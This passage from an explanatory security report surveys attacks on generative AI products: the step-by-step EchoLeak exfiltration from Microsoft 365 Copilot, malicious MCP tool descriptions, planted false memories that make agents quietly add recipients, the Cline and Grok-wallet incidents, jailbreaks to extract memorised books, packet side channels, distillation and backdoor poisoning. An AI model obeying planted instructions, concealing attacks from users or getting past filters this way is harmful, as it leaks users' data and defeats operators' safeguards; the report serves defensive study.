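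The hospital case is therefore a security matter, and the developer should handle it as urgently as a serious vulnerability. It is less clear whether the case should also get a CVE number. The CVE definition requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and here the harm falls on the hospital's systems, while the CVE number would be assigned to the model or the product built on it.

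## What changes when the model can act through tools

A chatbot without tools can harm its user only through what it writes. Suppose hidden text in the print shop's email leads the model to write that the July invoice is a duplicate and can be deleted. The user might check the invoice first, or ignore the advice. But if the email assistant has a delete function, the same hidden text can lead the model to write a tool call, and the software may delete the invoice before the user has read anything.

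The usual permission checks don't stop this because the model acts as a confused deputy. The tool call has the right format and the user's account has permission to delete mail, but the software can't determine whose words led to the call.

### Excessive agency and unsafe output handling

Two of the design mistakes on OWASP's list make a fooled model more dangerous. The first is excessive agency, which means the model has more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires. Suppose the email assistant's job is to answer questions about meetings and reply to invitations. It doesn't need a delete function. Its calendar tool has too many permissions if it logs in as an administrator and can open every employee's calendar. The assistant may have too much freedom if it sends replies without showing them to the user.

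The other is unsafe output handling, where software uses the model's output without checking it properly. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes research from October 2025 by Will Vandevanter of the security company Trail of Bits. He studied coding agents that could run certain commands without asking, such as `find` and `grep`, which normally just search files. The software checked the name of each command but not the options after it. Some commands have options that start other programs, so an attacker who influenced the options could run code of their choice.

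Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar flaw. An attacker could hide a harmful command inside `echo`, a permitted command that normally only prints text. The flaw had a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.20.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent has to do more than fool its model. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that make theft possible when an agent meets all of them:

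- It has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

The email assistant meets all three conditions. Suppose the print shop's email contains a hidden instruction to copy the user's latest bank statement into the reply. The mailbox holds the statement, the print shop wrote the email, and the send function delivers the reply. Removing any one condition stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful to the user.

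| Condition removed | Change to the assistant | Why the theft fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It can read only the conversation with the print shop | The bank statement never enters the prompt | Searches of the rest of the mailbox |
| Untrusted content | It can read only messages the user wrote | The hidden instruction never reaches the model | Answers based on other people's emails |
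| A way out | It can't send mail, and its answers can't contain links or outside images | The statement gets no further than the user's own screen | Automatic replies |

The routes by which data can leave are easy to overlook because there are so many. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show a clickable link can carry data out. A list of approved recipients wouldn't help in this example, because the user asked the assistant to reply to the print shop, so the shop would be on the list. Someone would have to check what the reply contains as well as where it goes.

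Preventing data from leaving the mailbox also doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the July invoice, which takes only untrusted content and a delete function. Meta's "Rule of Two", a later guideline for agents, covers this case by treating the ability to change things the same as the ability to communicate externally.

Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions. That is less true of the most robust models of late 2026, which resist most attempts. But theft remains possible as long as an agent meets all three conditions, because the model's resistance only reduces how often attempts succeed.

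### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that they could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches its steps to the safeguards that failed.

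The attacker controlled only the text of the email, which could come from any address. They had no account at the employee's company and couldn't ask Copilot anything. They also couldn't choose when Copilot would retrieve the email, since it retrieves material that seems relevant to the employee's question. To make a match more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics, such as staff leave, and repeated its instructions in each one.

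The attack then crossed five boundaries:

1. Microsoft had a filter to catch prompt injections in incoming text. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human reader and never mentioned AI, so the filter missed it.
2. Copilot put the outsider's email into the same prompt as the company's internal data. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in the prompt and wrote it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because an outsider's text directed the model to data that the outsider had no right to see.
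3. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them. The model wrote the link in another format.
4. A link normally does nothing until someone clicks it. Browsers load images automatically, however, so the researchers had the model present the address as an image. The browser's request for the image then carried the data with it.
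5. Copilot's web page could load images only from an approved list of sites. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so the data reached the attacker's server through Microsoft's own service.

The employee would have seen an answer to her question and perhaps a broken image. The answer wouldn't have named the email as a source, because the email contained an instruction not to mention it. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because she didn't have to open the email or click anything, although she did have to ask Copilot a question.

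According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and deployed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. They say Copilot now strips this type of link and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in some contexts. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

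Reddy and Gujral classify the retrieval of the email as excessive agency and the link as insecure output handling. The second label fits better, because Copilot has to read email to do its job and had no function for sending anything to the attacker. The data leaked through the web page that displayed Copilot's answers.

They also describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. That claim is too strong, since Willison lists similar weaknesses that researchers found in ChatGPT, Slack and other products from April 2023 onwards. Ravia makes the narrower claim that in the earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious material or the attacker could take only very limited data.

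Vendors promptly fixed almost all the weaknesses on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route an attacker could use to extract data. But people who connect their own choice of tools to an agent may open a new route that no vendor has checked.

### Misleading tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server. Each tool has a description of what it does and when to use it, and the agent's software puts these descriptions into the prompt so that the model can choose which tool to use. Anyone who writes a description can therefore supply text that the model may follow as an instruction.

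In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to two servers, a legitimate one for WhatsApp and another that offered a "random fact of the day". As SmarterArticles recounts, the second server first advertised a harmless tool, then later changed the description to include instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to a phone number the attacker controlled, in what looked like an ordinary message.

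The attack worked through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. The agent never had to use the malicious random-fact tool, so asking her to approve it would have given no protection.

Software could compare each description with the version the user approved and request approval again if the description has changed. That would have caught this attack, but not a description that was misleading from the start. The user would be more likely to notice an attack if the software showed her the full message and the recipient's number before sending, provided she read them.

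Tool descriptions also make the trifecta harder to assess. A user might stop her agent from reading email and web pages and believe she has removed all untrusted content, but a tool description written by a stranger still enters every prompt.

### False entries in long-term memory

Some agents save notes about their users and add relevant ones to later prompts. An attacker who uses an email or document to plant a false note can influence the agent long after that text has left the prompt. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an example from the security company Forcepoint. Hidden text in a document recommends a fake travel support company, and the assistant saves the recommendation as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant tells him to contact that company.

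A false note can also change what an agent does. In a test from *ZoneClaw* (2026), the user asks an agent to read her unread email and save any new information. One message falsely claims that an outside archive receives a copy of all outgoing mail for audits. In a later session, the user asks the agent to write to Sarah, and it adds the archive as a hidden recipient. One defence tested was a monitor that checked notes before the agent saved them. It detected the change of recipients but allowed the note because the audit explanation seemed plausible.

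The session in which the agent writes to Sarah doesn't have to include any untrusted email, so a developer who checks for the trifecta one session at a time would miss the danger. Memory counts as untrusted content if an outsider's text could have shaped it.

For an attack through memory to work, the agent has to store the false note, retrieve it at the right time and act on it:

P(attack works) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

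If an agent has a 95% chance of storing a false memory, an 80% chance of then retrieving it and a 75% chance of then acting on it, the attack works 57% of the time. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured these stages separately in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi K2.6 up to 95%. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. In tests of conversational behaviour where a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack worked 41.0% to 73.9% of the time.

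Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted much better, storing only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to affect an agent's actions. But Pulipaka and colleagues used one general template for all their attacks, and a more specialised attack did far better against the same model two months later.

That attack, MemGhost, comes from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model to write emails that plant false memories, using a local imitation of a personal agent for practice. Each attack on the real agent then had to succeed with a single email and no feedback. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, its reply gave the user no sign of the attack, and the memory affected a later session. Some agents answered a user's request in the foreground, and others checked the inbox on a schedule in the background.

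| Model and mode | Memory stored | User saw no sign | Later behaviour affected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, foreground | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

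Simple attacks, such as an email that just asked the agent to save the memory silently, never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the higher success rates came mostly from using a trained attacker. Each rate comes from only 56 test cases, and both models are older than the best available at the end of 2026.

MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory, but its replies often revealed the attack because they included its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks may become more dangerous as developers train agents to work quietly. They also assume that users don't read the agent's memory or tool-call log, which seems realistic for most people, particularly when an agent has been running for weeks.

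Existing defences helped only a little. A detector that inspected incoming email missed 91.59% of the attacks. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent did missed 93.46% on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, but only 40.38% on an agent built with Anthropic's software.

Telling the user about a suspicious memory doesn't always prevent harm. For *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted bad advice in the project notes that coding agents load at the start of every session. Claude Code mentioned the notes in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned them almost exclusively in its reasoning, which the developer may never read. Some agents identified the notes as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

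A false memory can also stay inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as money or health, and then lead the agent to send the information out. Piet, Das and colleagues' *Trojan Hippo* (2026) describes this attack.

### Evidence of real attacks in 2026

EchoLeak, the WhatsApp attack, the memory attacks and the forged click in Claude for Chrome were all demonstrations by researchers. They show that the attacks can work, but not that criminals use them. Researchers demonstrated many more attacks in 2026. In June, for example, the security company LayerX got AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026).

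Security vendors have detected real attempts at prompt injection, most of them crude. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, had a model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Many of the genuine instructions were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. Only a few were attempts to steal data, and the researchers found no significant use of the advanced techniques that others had published in 2025.

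Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for typical phrases would miss an attack as carefully worded as EchoLeak. The low skill Google found may therefore be typical only of the attacks that are easiest to find.

Other vendors reported similar activity. Unit 42 saw hidden instructions on live websites, including the first attempt it had seen to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates that report to 3 March and says it documented 22 techniques. Over 60 days, Microsoft counted 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant entries in AI memories, according to Automation Switch's *how ai agent memory gets poisoned*.

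SmarterArticles reports that Check Point, another security company, recorded roughly five times as many indirect prompt injections in May as in March, bringing them to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Some of that rise could come from better detectors or researchers testing their own systems. All these figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

Confirmed harm is much rarer. One case involved Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used a Claude agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone could submit a report, that its title went into the agent's prompt, and that the agent could run commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker combined prompt injection with tampering with a store of files that Cline's automated jobs reused. This gave the attacker a token for publishing new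 versions of Cline.

On 17 February, the attacker used the token to release a version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once. Cline withdrew the release and revoked the token the same day, and said OpenClaw itself wasn't malicious.

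The attacker had found a security researcher's test of the weakness before the researcher published it, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Cline's agent met all three conditions for data theft, with the token as the private data. The agent also had excessive agency, because it had permission to run any command, which is more than sorting bug reports should need.

The other case involved Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May, someone sent Grok a message in Morse code, and Bankr's agent treated Grok's reply as an instruction to pay. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the transferred tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

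Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the safeguard disappeared when the company rewrote the software. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr has since added a stricter block. The developer also said that 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing the token's holders replied that the attacker offered to return them only after the community had identified him.

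No private data left the system in this case, so checking for the trifecta wouldn't have revealed the danger. The attacker needed only a way to get text to the agent and a tool that could spend money. A limit on payments, or a rule that the wallet's owner must approve them, could have prevented the loss without making either model harder to fool.

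## How generative AI products leak data

EchoLeak used instructions planted in an email to take data, and an ordinary software bug exposed ChatGPT users' conversation titles in 2023. Generative AI products can leak data in four other ways.

| What leaks | Who can take it | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model memorised in training | Anyone who can send it prompts | Cleaner training data, refusals and output filters |
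| Files in a retrieval store | An ordinary user of the product | A permission check on every search |
| The topic of an encrypted conversation | Anyone who can watch the network | Disguising the size and timing of packets |
| The model itself | An intruder who copies the weights, or a customer who trains another model on the answers | Guarding the weights and detecting mass collection of answers |

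### Memorised training data

A model's weights can encode whole passages of its training text, even though the model doesn't keep that text in a database. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold a passage in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce it. A model may have memorised text that nobody has extracted.

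Training adjusts the weights to make the next token of each training passage more probable. A passage that occurs once changes them slightly, and other passages may then undo the change. A passage that occurs thousands of times pushes the weights in the same direction each time. Small gains per token matter a great deal, because the model has to get every token right to reproduce the passage:

P(whole passage) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

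If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the model reproduces the passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so about 61% of the time.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) measured how repeating an email address in training data affects whether a model leaks it. The study used seven small open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers generated 315,000 replies and searched them for real addresses from those emails. The models produced three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, or about 1 in 600, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times, or about 1 in 4. An address can recur that often because people copy the sender's signature into every reply.

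Larger models leaked more. When the prompt was only a blank email header, a model with 160 million weights produced six real addresses in 5,000 replies, while a model from the same family with 1.4 billion weights produced 263.

A model can leak text that appears in only one of its training documents. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. However, a single document can repeat the same text many times.

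### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first seemed to resist training data extraction. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave it thousands of random snippets to continue. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from the web. It had been fine-tuned to reply as an assistant rather than continue a text.

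The researchers then asked the model to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions, it often began producing unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest had over 4,000 characters, and some contained personal details of real people.

OpenAI hadn't published the training data, so the researchers combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for matches. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. They chose that threshold because news articles written after the largest collections were made never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with them, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe.

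The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it 90 days later. It didn't work on the other production models they tried, but it showed that a model fine-tuned as an assistant can still hold training text that it almost never produces in normal use.

### Books from production models

Researchers have since recovered much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 simply complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers varied the spelling and layout of the request automatically until one version worked. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

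| Model | Tries needed for a jailbreak | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These shares count only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. As a check, the researchers tried the same procedure on a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

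Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and two novels that are out of copyright. But most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, so the results don't show how much of a typical book a model memorises.

Readers also can't use the table to rank the models, because the settings differed. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the 4.0% score understates how much the model had memorised.

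Extracting a published novel mainly harms its copyright holder, since the text isn't secret, but a model can memorise a private document in the same way if it gets into the training data. Refusals and output filters make memorised text harder to extract but don't remove it from the weights. Ahmed and colleagues got past some of these safeguards by asking for shorter pieces of text.

Developers can remove personal details, passwords and repeated text before training, but removing duplicates may not be enough. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, two models trained on a deduplicated collection produced slightly more memorised text than the same models trained on the original. If a password has already reached a training set, its owner should change it, which makes the memorised copy useless.

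### Telling real secrets from invented ones

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant how to connect to a payment service, and the example it writes contains an access key. The model may have memorised someone's real key or hallucinated a string with the right prefix and length, and the programmer can't tell which from the answer.

Most of the email addresses and phone numbers that models produce are invented. In one test by Makhlouf and colleagues, a model with 1.3 billion weights produced an average of 1,632 different email addresses per 5,000 replies, but only 27 matched the Enron data. Of 939 phone numbers, 15 matched. The researchers checked only against Enron's emails, so they would have missed real addresses from elsewhere. Some of the matches could also be guesses, because a model can combine a name with the company's usual address format, but a correct guess still exposes a real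 person's contact details.

Access keys are much harder to guess. If a key contains 32 random characters, each with 16 possible values, there are 16^32, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. If a model outputs an exact copy of a real key, that key was almost certainly in its training data or its input.

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on code containing keys they had generated, then tried to recover the keys. They used the models' answers to train a local copy, which they could search without sending more queries. They discarded candidates that had the wrong prefix, characters or length, or that were too repetitive. Even so, only about 2% of the remaining candidates for OpenAI keys and about 24% of those for Google keys were real.

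The researchers also tried the method on three deployed models, Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They show six keys from these tests, and a GitHub search found all six in public code. For ethical reasons, they didn't test whether the keys worked. The matches are good evidence of memorisation, but some of the keys may have expired or been samples that never worked. An attacker could also have found these keys on GitHub without a model. The danger is greater when the owner has deleted a key from public code but never cancelled it.

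A match between a model's output and ordinary prose has to be long enough to rule out coincidence, and researchers disagree about how to measure this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then gave them plot summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The researchers reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of the original wording of some books.

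Cooper argues that this measure is invalid. It counts any run of five words, whereas the usual standard is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A five-word match could be a common phrase, or the model could have assembled it from words in the plot summary. In 24 of the 243 results, the measured share of the book was 20–51%, although no reply matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. The researchers could have estimated the number of false matches by running the same procedure on books published after the models' training, but they didn't.

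Cooper also co-wrote the study of production models, which used a rival measure, but the missing check is a serious gap regardless of who points it out. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are real extraction. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out memorised text, but the 85–90% figure does not reliably measure how much.

The programmer in the example shouldn't test the key by using it, because if it works she will have entered someone else's account. She can report the key to the payment service, which can check it against its records and cancel it if it's real.

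### Files the user is not allowed to open

An employee can get confidential information from a workplace assistant without any trick or special skill. Suppose a receptionist at a hotel chain asks the staff assistant, "What pay rises are planned this year?" The best match in the retrieval store is a confidential spreadsheet of managers' salaries. She couldn't open that file, but the program that built the store logged in as an administrator and copied everything. The search compares the meaning of her question with the text without checking who is asking. The assistant then adds the spreadsheet to the prompt, and the model summarises it for her.

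The assistant is again a confused deputy, but here the classical fix works because the software can identify the user who asked the question. The store can keep each file's access list beside its text. Before building the prompt, the search can drop any files the user isn't allowed to open, so the model can't reveal those files because it never receives them. A system prompt instruction not to discuss salaries is a poor substitute, since users can get around such instructions.

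The check can still fail if the access lists are out of date. A manager who moves to another department may lose access to the original spreadsheet on Monday but keep it through the assistant until the store updates on Friday. Asking the document system for current permissions at every search avoids this but takes longer. Any summary of the spreadsheet that the assistant saves also needs the same restrictions as the original. Otherwise, the assistant could write a summary for the finance director and later retrieve it for the receptionist.

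Sometimes the permissions themselves are wrong. Someone may have shared the spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. Even an assistant that follows the permissions will find it for anyone who asks about pay. The only fix is to correct the file's sharing settings, so a company should review its files' sharing settings before it connects an assistant.

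Attackers can also find out whether a retrieval store holds a particular document. Makhlouf and colleagues examined an attack in which someone who already has a text sends part of it as a question and compares the answer with the rest. A close match suggests that the product retrieved the document. If the store holds medical records, this could confirm that a certain person was a patient. The attack's success depended heavily on the data and the method. Permission checks protect documents the attacker can't open, but they don't help with a public chatbot that searches the same store for every visitor.

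### What encrypted traffic reveals

A side channel is a way of learning something from how a system behaves rather than from the data it's meant to reveal. For example, an observer can learn about a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of encrypted packets, the small units in which data travels over a network.

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The usual encryption for web traffic, TLS, hides the words but adds a constant amount, C, to the size of each piece:

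encrypted size = original size + C

If each packet carries one token plus a fixed 40 bytes of overhead, encrypted sizes of 45, 43 and 48 bytes reveal tokens of five, three and eight characters. The time between packets also varies with the work the model is doing. Answers about the same subject tend to use similar words, so their sequences of packet sizes and timings share some patterns.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could use these patterns to recognise a topic. With help from a language model, the two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They recorded the encrypted traffic and trained three kinds of classifier, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, to recognise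 the money laundering conversations. They held back a fifth of the 100 versions for testing.

Precision and recall measure how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Combining precision at every level of recall gives a single score, where 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic.

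A real observer would see far more unrelated conversations than the test contained. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations per target. For 17 models, they reported 100% precision while catching a fifth of the target conversations. That sounds alarming, but it rests on a small test. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations flagged by mistake,

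precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

The published figures imply that each test included about 2,340 unrelated questions. A precision of 100% means the classifier flagged none of them. If it had flagged one, the false positive rate would be 1/2,340, and precision at 20% recall would drop from 100% to about 4.5%. The test was too small to distinguish a highly precise attack from one that mostly produces false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution for similar reasons.

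The attack could also become stronger. In a separate test on one model, it improved as the researchers collected more training data. An internet provider or government could watch the same person over many conversations, which would help it rule out false alarms. Even an uncertain match might be dangerous for someone who could be arrested for asking about a subject.

The researchers tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was particularly hard to protect:

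- Adding random-length text to each piece lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Grouping worked much better for most of the other models tested.
- Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but this method typically doubles or triples the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, although it doesn't remove the leak. They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act and others never replied. The scores for the 28 models predate the fixes.

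Other side channels need different access. A provider may reuse work it has already done for a similar prompt, which makes the answer start sooner. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which a customer on the same server used this difference in timing to test guesses about what other people had asked. Random padding wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker measures the response time of their own requests.

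### Copying the model

An attacker can copy a model by stealing its weights or by training another model on its answers. Stealing the weights requires access to the file that holds them, for example through a break-in or a dishonest employee. The thief then has an exact copy and can remove its safeguards, as users of an open-weight model can.

The file's size helps defenders somewhat, because a large file takes longer to copy. A model with 520 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte. If the servers that hold it can send only 10 megabits per second to the outside, copying it takes more than nine days. Unless the developer has published the weights, strict limits on who can read the file and how much data can leave therefore give a company time to notice the theft.

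Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Someone sends the original model many questions and uses its replies as training examples. The new model learns to imitate the original but has different weights and usually copies only some of its abilities. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distillation by an outsider against the provider's terms is a form of copying without permission.

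Laboratories and governments disclosed several such campaigns in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer, so a provider has to compare accounts to find a campaign like this.

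In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the firms had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also said that grey-market intermediaries hid where requests came from, and that the firms spread their requests over several providers and switched routes when blocked.

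The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to collect its models' protected reasoning, the steps a model works through before its final answer. OpenAI hides this reasoning partly because it's useful for training. For example, it can show another model how to solve a mathematics problem as well as the result. OpenAI traced the campaign back to early July. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating conversations, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

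All three disclosures concern distillation, not stolen weights. They come from companies that compete with the accused firms and from a government that regards those firms as strategic rivals. Outsiders can't check the numbers of accounts and exchanges, which come from the providers' own records. It is even harder to establish how much the copied answers contributed to any particular Chinese model.

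Ordinary distillation is also hard to treat as a vulnerability, because each request may be one a paying customer could properly make. The provider can verify customers' identities, limit use and look for coordinated accounts, but it can't stop selling answers. The campaign against OpenAI is closer to a conventional breach of confidentiality, since the operators obtained text that the company had withheld.

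## Tampering with training data, model files and software dependencies

An attacker can compromise a generative AI product before anyone uses it, by tampering with the training data, model files or code libraries that its developer gets from outside sources. Supply chain weaknesses were the most common kind in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues sampled, though most were accidental.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

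Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Bias can also come from training data. If the recruitment assistant's model learned from the past hiring decisions of a company that favoured men, the assistant may give women lower scores, although nobody planned it. This bias affects ordinary CVs, so a tester who compares enough matched pairs will find it.

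Now suppose someone adds training examples in which every member of an invented rowing club gets a top score. The assistant still treats ordinary applicants fairly and passes the same test, but an applicant who knows the secret can get a top score by listing the club on his CV. An attacker could also poison the data without a trigger like the club's name, for instance to lower the scores of everyone from one town. A tester could detect that difference but might not realise that someone had caused it deliberately.

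A tester is very unlikely to find a trigger by chance. If the trigger is a string of ten lowercase letters, there are 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possibilities. A program that tried a thousand per second would need about 4,500 years to try them all.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents of that length were enough to poison every size of model trained in the study.

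The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

The test used a harmless behaviour, in which the model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

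| Model size, in weights | Training text, in tokens | Share of the tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training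 data.

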